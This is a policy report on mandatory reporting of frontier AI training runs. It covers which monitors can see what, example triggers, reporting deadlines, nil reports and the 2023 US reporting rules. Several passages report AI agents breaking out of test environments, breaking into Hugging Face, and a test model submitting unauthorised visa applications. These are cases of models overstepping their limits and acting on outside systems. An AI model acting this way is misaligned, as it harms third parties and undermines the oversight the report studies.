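# Mandatory reporting on frontier AI training runs: what a risk monitor must be entitled to know

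## Who monitors frontier AI, and what there is to see in a training run

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable artificial intelligence systems of their time. A few companies build them, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI) and some Chinese. They produce each model through a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The run adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts text, writes code or carries out tasks well. Since 2023, governments have set up offices to watch this work for danger. Some test models for skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Others supervise compliance with a law or collect reports of accidents. In this report, "monitor" means any of these offices. Mandatory reporting legally requires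 developers to tell a monitor what they are doing, for instance that they are about to start a large run or that a model has done something nobody told it to do.

The case for mandatory reporting starts from the fact that a monitor learns most of what it knows from the companies it watches. Developers keep the models on servers they control, run the first tests and read the first results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this. The law leaves companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. But officials can't verify a claim until they hear it. In 2026, OpenAI and other firms disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents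 (models that act on computers by themselves) had broken out of their test environments, "often weeks or months after they occurred", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Some became known only because independent researchers found them.

A body responsible for raising an alarm needs an entitlement, meaning a legal right to receive or demand information. Without one, it has to wait for the company to contact it. This matters most if the body has promised to act on a trigger (a condition fixed in advance), such as a training run above a stated size or a model acting on outside systems without permission. How much a monitor with this right could see depends on the stage the model has reached.

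### From the chip order to the release

A run begins as a plan. Months before training, a developer decides how large a model to build and how many chips to give it. The usual measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform in making the model, and it is the product of three quantities: how many chips, how fast each one works, and for how long. Take 25,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

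25,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.08 × 10^26

or, in the shorthand of the field, about 10^26 operations. One such chip working alone would need nearly 7,000 years. Fifty thousand of them would need 50 days, so the figure fixes the size of the computation and leaves the hardware and the calendar open.

Compute appeals to monitors because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before the run starts, when there is no model to test. But it measures effort, which is an imperfect guide to danger. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, because better data and methods get more out of each operation.

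At the planning stage, the developer has the budget, the schedule and the compute estimate. If it rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many it has reserved. Without help from either, an outsider can use satellite photographs, building permits and applications for grid connections to identify a data centre and roughly estimate its power supply. The outsider can't tell from these whether the data centre will train one large model or many small ones, or only answer customers' questions.

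Governments also hold export records. American firms need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some of the licensing files. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. As of May none of the approved chips had shipped. The files were nearly useless for learning about training runs because they listed buyers and quantities, and a licence doesn't record what a chip is later used to compute. Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that Commerce addressed only on November 16, with an interim rule. Sales inside the United States need no export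 licence.

Pre-training comes next. In this long stage, the model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. The run produces a lot of evidence, including logs of the falling error rate, lists of the data, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at successive points in training. A tester can examine a checkpoint like any other model. The developer has all of this evidence. A cloud provider might notice that thousands of chips are busy, but nobody else can see the run unless someone discloses it.

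The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks while software scores each attempt and strengthens whatever earned a good score. This stage has changed what there is to monitor. The tasks now often involve a web browser or a command line, so the model is already acting on computers during training. The evidence includes transcripts of the attempts, alerts from monitoring software and records of staff interventions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, on OpenAI's decision to open its systems to four outside evaluators, gives a good inventory of what a laboratory could show outsiders. OpenAI listed checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the engineers responsible. One evaluator, the research group METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement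 learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will receive flagged behaviours and intervention records to judge whether a model could work covertly against its developer and whether the safeguards would catch it. Without such access, outsiders would see none of this evidence unless an agent escaped and reached someone else's system.

In testing, the developer measures what the model can do, including with its safeguards off, since a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to. Scores alone can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* quotes him recommending "looking at the entire set of steps that an agent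 took", so a monitor should ask for transcripts as well as scores.

Testing has also left evidence in government hands that apparently went unrecognised. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that on October 8, 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model never hacked its systems. Nothing in the official's account suggests that staff had noticed the applications before Anthropic called. Anthropic itself discovered these and other incidents only in late September. Under a duty to report, a developer can disclose only what it has detected, and here it detected the applications up to four months after the model submitted them.

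After testing a model, and before or sometimes instead of releasing it, the company uses it internally to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The usage logs, which record who uses the model and for what, stay inside the company. Outsiders rely on the company's public statements, though SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of the risks of internal use to the state.

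Outsiders first see the model itself at release. The developer typically publishes a system card (a document describing the model and its tests), and anyone with an account can start probing the model. Even then, the public version has safeguards, and most American developers don't release the weights. A monitor that relied on public information would learn of a dangerous capability on the same day as the people who might misuse it.

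### The monitors

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests models by agreement with developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* counts more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic have had partnerships with CAISI since 2024, now under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier lab now takes part, although Meta is not among the five companies named in the coverage.

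CAISI still had a bad year. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence"). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

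The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests models before and after release and depends on companies' consent. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and can demand documents by law.

Two American states have their own monitors. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which normally handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports under SB 53. A new office within New York's financial regulator will oversee developers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

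The White House has recently added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It runs no tests but has begun telling companies to report to it.

### Four channels, and the law behind each

Information reaches these bodies in four ways. A developer can give advance notice of a training run, let the monitor's staff test a model, or report incidents. Someone other than the developer, such as an auditor or inspector, can also independently check what the developer has said. The legal position of each, as of early December 2026, is as follows.

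| Channel | Where a law requires it | Where it rests on goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of training runs | EU, once a developer knows that a model will pass a stated size | US, where a federal duty dating from 2023 ended in 2025; UK |
| Access to models | EU, if the AI Office demands it | US and UK |
| Incident reports | EU; California; New York from January 2027 | US federal government; UK |
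| Independent checks | EU, through the AI Office's own powers; Illinois from 2028, through annual audits | Rest of the US; UK |

US government access to frontier models is voluntary by design. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to see the most capable models 30 days before release. Lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) stressed that the order creates no mandatory clearance. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but industry objected. The government uses a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify, and when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had not released the framework it finalized in August. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which models the government has had a chance to see.

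Federal officials have described incident reporting as compulsory without making it so. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force declared that notification "is not optional" and that it applied to all AI companies. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. One week later, on October 16, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents in training and testing, which ask developers to voluntarily share details of "control incidents" and near misses with CAISI and the National Security Agency. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the agencies use "control incident" for cases where an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. In mid-November the task force was still discussing national reporting standards, and the bills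 in Congress that would impose a duty to report had not become law. The binding rules for developers in the United States today are state laws, chiefly California's, which Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises as requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Independent checks have advanced fastest through voluntary commitments. In September six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to outside assessment of their safety controls, and on December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo and the two other evaluators are part of the same effort. Some of its promises to them go further than anything NIST's May announcement describes for CAISI. The announcement mentions evaluations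 and research but not source code or training data. But OpenAI picks the evaluators, and, as the Associated Press pointed out, it can limit their access or do without their evaluations.

Because of this patchwork, legal rights and technical skill sit in different offices. CAISI has done dozens of evaluations but has no right to be told that a run is starting. Cal OES has a right to incident reports but is only now gaining staff who can interpret them (a co-writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined). Ziosi writes that California still needs, among other things, stronger evaluation capacity and a way to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. The EU AI Office has the widest rights of these bodies, but it must use them on companies that do most of their training on another continent.

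## Working back from a trigger to the information it needs

The triggers that a monitor might own come from what policy researchers call if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the pattern: if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place. The example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a model that can meaningfully help novices make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a developer finds that its model can do this, it tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time.

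Developers wrote most of these if-then commitments for themselves, so the company that has to notice the "if" already has the model, the logs and the test results. A government office with the same trigger has to notice something that happens inside another organization. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a good case for governments adopting such triggers, arguing that they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. It adds that states need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority and resources. Information belongs on that list too, because a monitor usually needs a law or a contract to get it and can't arrange either in a week.

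Proposals for reporting often start from a list of topics. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists four categories: notice before a frontier training run, information about security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. These lists are sensible, but a topic alone doesn't determine how recent the information must be or what the monitor can do if an answer looks wrong. It is better to start from the trigger and ask six questions about it.

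1. What must someone observe to know that the condition holds?
2. Who has that observation?
3. How late can the news arrive and still be useful?
4. How can the monitor check it?
5. What will the monitor need to ask next?
6. Does the monitor have a right to each of these things?

Whether a monitor is entitled to the first report, to the means of checking it and to answers to follow-up questions are three separate questions, because it can easily have one right without the others. It may also have a power it has never used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) found that US agencies could use some existing powers immediately, while others required new regulations but no new legislation.

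### Four example triggers

The scale trigger fires when a developer is about to begin a training run that it expects to use more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. At that point the only evidence is the developer's plan, which consists of a compute estimate and a start date.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a value for the capability trigger that outsiders could check. Models are tested on a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The trigger fires if a model, released or not, completes all 32 steps at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The definition has to include the budget because models do better with more tokens. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million improved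 results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

No model completed it in full before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so this trigger has already fired for two developers. It remains useful for identifying the next developers to reach it, though a monitor starting today would also want a higher rung. Anterola and colleagues put intrusion without human help into well-defended targets at the top of their ladder.

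The automation trigger here is the point at which AI systems do half of a developer's AI research and engineering with only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, in which this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Another five months of the same percentage-point gains would bring it to 51%.

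A single unauthorized action by a model on a computer system outside the developer's control is enough to meet the incident trigger, whether the model was in training, testing or internal use, and whether or not anyone suffered damage. Harmless cases count because they may be early warnings. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control, describes some contained events as possible "canaries in the coal mine" and warns that a monitor looking only for catastrophes would miss them.

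The table applies the six questions to each trigger, with the legal position as of early December 2026.

| Trigger | What to observe | Who holds it | Latest useful news | How to check | What to ask next | Right to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: a run above 10^26 operations is about to begin | Planned compute and start date | Developer; cloud provider in part | Before the run starts | Chip counts, power use, cloud records | How will the developer protect the weights? When will it test? | EU: yes. US and UK: no |
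| Capability: one full completion of the 32-step range at 100 million tokens | Test results and transcripts, with safeguards off | Developer; outside testers if invited | Before internal use if possible, and well before release | Repeat the test | Who can use the model? What happens with a larger budget? | EU: on demand. US and UK: goodwill |
| Automation: AI does half of the developer's AI research | Share of work done by AI; pace of progress | Developer | Within a month | Usage logs, a sample of tasks, benchmark trends | Who reviews the work? Where does the research compute go? | No law names the figure; California receives summaries of internal-use risks |
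| Incident: a model acts on an outside system without authorization | Logs, alerts and transcripts | Developer; the victim, if it notices | One day after detection | Compare the developer's logs with the victim's | Is the agent still running? What access does it still have? | EU and California: yes, with limits. New York: from January 2027. US federal government and UK: goodwill |

The automation row is the weakest. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators developers should report. For capability, the American gap is legal, since CAISI's testing agreements have no legal basis, as The Next Web notes.

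### How late the news may arrive

News is in time if

reporting delay + time to analyse + time to decide + time to act < time left,

where the time left runs from the moment the condition holds until the harm, the release or whatever else the monitor hopes to get ahead of. A monitor can estimate its own three terms from exercises. Then it can work out the longest reporting delay it can afford, and write that into the rule.

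Take a run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

Suppose developers report their runs after each quarter ends, with the first quarter's report due on April 15. If a run starts on January 1 and finishes on January 30, the monitor learns of it 75 days later, too late to affect the run itself, however quickly its staff work.

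A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the same chips takes about 145 days and ends around May 25. The April report arrives on day 104, while the run is still going. If the monitor needs 10 days to analyse it, 5 to decide and 15 to act, perhaps by getting its testers access to a checkpoint, it finishes on day 134, about 11 days before the run ends. A rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have given developers 30 days to answer follow-up questions. If the monitor has a question and waits the full 30 days for an answer, it finishes on day 164, almost three weeks after the run ends.

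Advance notice solves most of this. The BIS proposal would have required developers to report each quarter on runs planned for the next six months, but quarterly reporting leaves gaps. A developer that decided on April 16, one day after a filing date, to start a 29-day run at once would have finished in mid-May and owed no notice until July 15. Requiring notice as soon as a developer decides to train would close this gap. The monitor above needs 30 days in all, so it would have to receive notice 30 days before the start to act before training begins.

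Real runs often take longer than the 29 days in the example, and Chan and colleagues put the longest at three months or more. But the duration is partly the developer's choice, since 400,000 of the same chips can perform 10^26 operations in about a week.

For the capability trigger, the monitor's own work may take up most of the time. The June 2026 executive order allows at most 30 days, ending when a model first goes to "trusted partners", the selected organisations that get early access. The same monitor, needing 10, 5 and 15 days, would use all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposed framework making CAISI's evaluation mandatory before release would still let a developer ship its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to finish in time. Even a fast monitor can be late if its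 deadline is the release date, because developers use new models internally first.

Automation could shorten all of these intervals. Chan and colleagues use estimates of how much AI progress extra research effort has produced in the past to calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a quarterly report would cover two and a half years' worth. The estimate rests on limited data and assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, holds progress back. Even so, it is a reason to ask for the automation figure monthly while it is still easy to collect.

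Anterola and colleagues propose a different trigger for automated research, which fires when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Outsiders can calculate it from benchmark scores. But by the time it fires, the developer has already made 15 months' worth of normal progress, so it works better as a check on the share that a developer reports than as a first warning.

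### What silence means

If a developer reports no incidents for a quarter, the monitor can't tell from that alone whether nothing happened, a model did something nobody noticed, the company's lawyers decided an event didn't count, or somebody kept quiet.

The monitor learns little from a quarter without a report. In an invented example, it believes there was a 20% chance of a reportable incident and a 50% chance that the developer would fail to report one. The probability of an unreported incident is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the probability of no incident and no report is 0.80. When no report comes, the chance that there was an incident is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11%, so the silence has only cut the monitor's estimate roughly in half.

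A nil report is a required statement that nothing reportable happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an incident in a given quarter, and half of incidents would normally go unreported. Requiring a senior officer to search the logs and sign a nil report each quarter, with a penalty for a false statement, might cut that share to 10%. After a signed nil report, the chance that there was an incident would then be 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. Whatever the true figures, the duty also helps because the monitor knows whom to call if a statement doesn't arrive.

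The 2024 BIS proposal included a kind of nil report, an "affirmation of no applicable activities", but only developers that had already notified BIS of a training run or a large computing cluster would have had to file it, for the next seven quarters. BIS couldn't have told whether a company that had never filed had no large run or hadn't read the rule. Extending the duty would have added little burden, since BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. A monitor could ask for nil reports from every developer with enough chips to exceed the threshold.

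Nil reports can't reveal what a developer has missed. Anthropic's test model submitted one of its visa applications in May 2026, and the company found out only in late September, so a nil report for the second quarter would have been honest but wrong. A nil report should therefore list which logs the company searched and for what period, and it should be easy to correct. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions the immunity provisions in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, and a similar protection could cover a company that amends a nil report as soon as it finds a mistake. The same report warns of reporting fatigue, which is a good reason to keep the form short.

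Underreporting is already a worry under the EU's rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should read the duty to report broadly. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with two other 2026 incidents, which came to light after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more expensive remedy, keeping resident inspectors at power plants who don't have to wait for a report. Chan and colleagues cite this as a model for placing independent auditors or supervisors inside AI companies.

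### Who defines the measurement

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that could complete the 32-step range. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" under its own cyber threshold, added safeguards and restricted access to some capabilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored three times as high but triggered nothing under the company's policy, because that policy no longer had a cyber threshold. An earlier version of the policy had left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues use the two cases to argue for a common minimum.

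California's SB 53 doesn't set a shared threshold. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a monitor that relies on such a framework may believe it controls a trigger that the developer can still change.

Whoever picks the number of test attempts also partly decides whether the trigger fires. A model that would complete the range on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 40. To address this, Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance. They also want the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to exceed zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the interval they choose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the only real safeguard is the fixed number of attempts.

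Dates can be just as important. To test for a jump in the pace of research, Anterola and colleagues compare each new model with one that the same company released at least three months earlier:

pace = (new score − old score) ÷ (time between releases)

The trigger fires if the pace of improvement from one model to the next is at least five times the baseline. Mythos Preview scored 161 on a composite index of benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier, a pace of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline from Anthropic's older models was 16.4, so the ratio was about 2.7 and the trigger did not fire. Both scores came from Anthropic's own version of the index, for which it chose the benchmarks, and it also controlled the release dates. If another model gained 25 points in 100 days, the ratio would be 5.6 and the trigger would fire. Holding that model back for two more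 weeks would lower the ratio to 4.9 without changing the model or what staff could do with it. Anterola and colleagues say that outside audits may be needed for this reason, and would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available internally.

A monitor can own a trigger without running the test itself, provided that it approves the method and can have someone repeat the result. Simply giving every measurement to the government would not provide an independent check. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch errors, and recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent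 assessors.

### The objection that triggers are too vague

A sceptic could say this is premature, because nobody can specify the triggers well enough to list the data they need. There is plenty of evidence for this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no single authoritative set. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Developers also have trouble with their own thresholds. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found Anthropic's threshold for automated research fairly precise, but found no indication of how the company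 would measure it.

The objection is strongest for biology. Anterola and colleagues tried and failed to derive a biological threshold with the method they used for cyber. No existing test was at once hard enough for current models, widely accepted and able to cover every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out. They also couldn't calibrate against past attacks, because sophisticated modern ones have essentially never happened.

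For these four triggers, though, the information the monitor needs depends much less on the exact threshold than the objection assumes. Whether the cyber trigger is set at one completion in ten or five in ten, the monitor needs the same transcripts, token budget, test set-up and access to repeat the test. Raising the scale trigger from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations changes only the deadline, since the monitor still needs a compute estimate and a start date. So a legislature can fix the right to information in law and leave the number to a regulator who can revise it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written about a hypothetical government-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends setting reporting thresholds very conservatively while better ones are being developed. An unnecessary report takes up some staff time, but it does much less harm than an unnecessary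 halt to a training run.

Waiting for better definitions is also a problem, because they depend on evidence that the companies hold. *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy, while delay leaves society exposed. Reporting duties are one way out of this dilemma. In biology a monitor can't yet use a yes-or-no trigger, but it can ask for the results of trials in which people attempt parts of a weapons-related task with and without a model's help. Anterola and colleagues identify the missing evidence as estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that still hold attackers back, such as obtaining the materials and turning an agent into a usable weapon.

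## Reporting training runs and computing clusters: the US order of 2023 and its revocation in 2025

The US government briefly had a way to demand some of this evidence. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mostly instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the largest models and the owners of the largest computing clusters. Commerce collected one round of answers and drafted a rule for regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The details still matter to anyone designing a monitor, because no other federal scheme has come as close to giving the government advance notice of training runs, and because the legal power to require the reports came from an older statute that the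 revocation left in place.

### Who had to report, and what

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) applied to companies developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of weights, was trained on broad data, worked in many contexts, and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards.

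A developer can't know before training whether its model will fit this description. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, three interim conditions applied:

- a model whose training used more than 10^26 operations;
- a model that trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes, and used more than 10^23 operations;
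- a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the reporting threshold, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days if it ran at full speed. Real chips fall well short of their maximum. If each chip has a maximum of 10^15 operations a second and sustains 40% of it, the smallest reportable cluster has 100,000 chips and would take 29 days, as in the earlier example. A list of such clusters would have shown Commerce where a reportable run could take place.

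The cluster reports offered no such backup for biological models, because a thousand of the same chips, a hundredth of a reportable cluster, would reach 10^23 operations in about three days. The biological condition also fit poorly with the order's definition, since a model trained mainly on gene sequences isn't obviously trained on "broad data".

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including its physical and digital security against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and possessed the model's weights and how the weights were protected, which matters because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done to make the model safer.

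NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, the order required developers to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Cluster owners had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

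### A survey power from 1950

Even when the president orders it to act, an agency needs authority from a statute to impose a duty on private companies. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the President could direct industrial production towards defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information, require reports, inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. The power expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. A 2012 executive order passed this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which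 also handles export controls.

Before 2023, the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024). BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

BIS used the same tool again on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers were the first reports under section 4.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the proposed rule that September, calls the survey a pilot but gives neither the number of respondents nor any findings. The Defense Production Act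 would have limited what BIS could publish in any case, because it bars disclosure of such answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

A monitor can learn from a survey of this kind where the industry stood on one date, but not what a developer decided a month later. Because BIS chose the recipients, it would have sent no questions to a company it hadn't noticed.

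### The rule that BIS proposed

The rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024 would have turned the survey into an ongoing duty to report. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. It would also have covered the foreign branches of American companies, so a company could not have avoided the duty just by training a model in a data centre abroad.

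BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but made it more precise. The rule covered any training run above that size that a company was conducting or planned to conduct within six months, whatever the model's likely capabilities, whereas the order's interim condition described a model that had already used that much compute. The rule defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of such steps, so a developer that counted each as one could report a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 0.9 × 10^26, below the threshold. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

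The cluster test changed more. BIS dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by fast links. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded large clusters with slower connections.

A developer would have emailed BIS on the 15th of every January, April, July and October to identify its reportable runs and clusters. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. These had to cover the order's topics, but the rule expressly allowed BIS to ask about others. A developer with nothing further to report would still have had to file the seven quarterly nil reports described earlier.

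BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. The low end was zero because BIS believed that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's time per quarter.

The proposal set no penalty amounts. Bullock describes the rule as legally enforceable, with potential civil and criminal penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments that developers had already made. BIS also had to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act, which bars penalties for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number that already covered its other industry surveys.

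### One developer, two quarters

Suppose that the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and take an invented American developer called Alder. In February, Alder decides to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, starting on June 2, on a new cluster of 120,000 chips. Each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second and sustains 4 × 10^14. The cluster's maximum is 1.2 × 10^20, so Alder must report it as well as the run. The run will take

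3 × 10^26 ÷ (120,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

The rule fixed Alder's deadlines but set none for BIS. The dates on which BIS acts below are therefore assumptions, and fairly quick ones.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15 | Alder notifies BIS of the run and the cluster |
| April 22 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 22 | Alder's answers are due, after 30 days |
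| May 27 | BIS finds that the answers omit a contractor that will hold a copy of the weights |
| June 2 | Training starts |
| June 10 | Alder's corrected answers are due, after 14 days |
| June 13 | BIS asks Alder to clarify one answer |
| June 20 | Alder's clarification is due, after 7 days |
| July 15 | Alder notifies BIS of the current run and another that it plans for November |
| July 22 | BIS sends new questions |
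| August 13 | Training ends |
| August 21 | Alder's answers are due |

BIS learns of the run 48 days before it starts, which is enough time for a monitor that needs 30 days to analyse a report, decide and act. But the email only identifies the run, and Alder can take until May 22, 11 days before training starts, to explain how it will protect the weights. BIS notices the missing contractor six days before training starts, but Alder's corrected answers aren't due until eight days after it starts. The proposed rule gave BIS no power to delay the run or attach conditions to it, even if Alder's answers were perfect.

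Alder sends its August answers eight days after training ends, when it has barely begun to test the finished model. BIS's next regular questions follow the October 15 filing. If BIS sends them on October 22 and Alder takes the full 30 days to answer, BIS receives the test results on November 21. If Alder releases the model on October 1, BIS gets those results seven weeks after release. In the meantime, BIS could ask Alder to clarify its earlier answers within 7 days, but the rule allowed these requests only for clarification, and Alder could argue that new test results go beyond that.

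### Which triggers the scheme would have served

The scale trigger fits this scheme best of the four example triggers. The order used the same threshold, BIS could have demanded the start date and the compute estimate, and the reporting duty covered planned runs. The main weakness was that a developer could plan and finish a short run between two filing dates.

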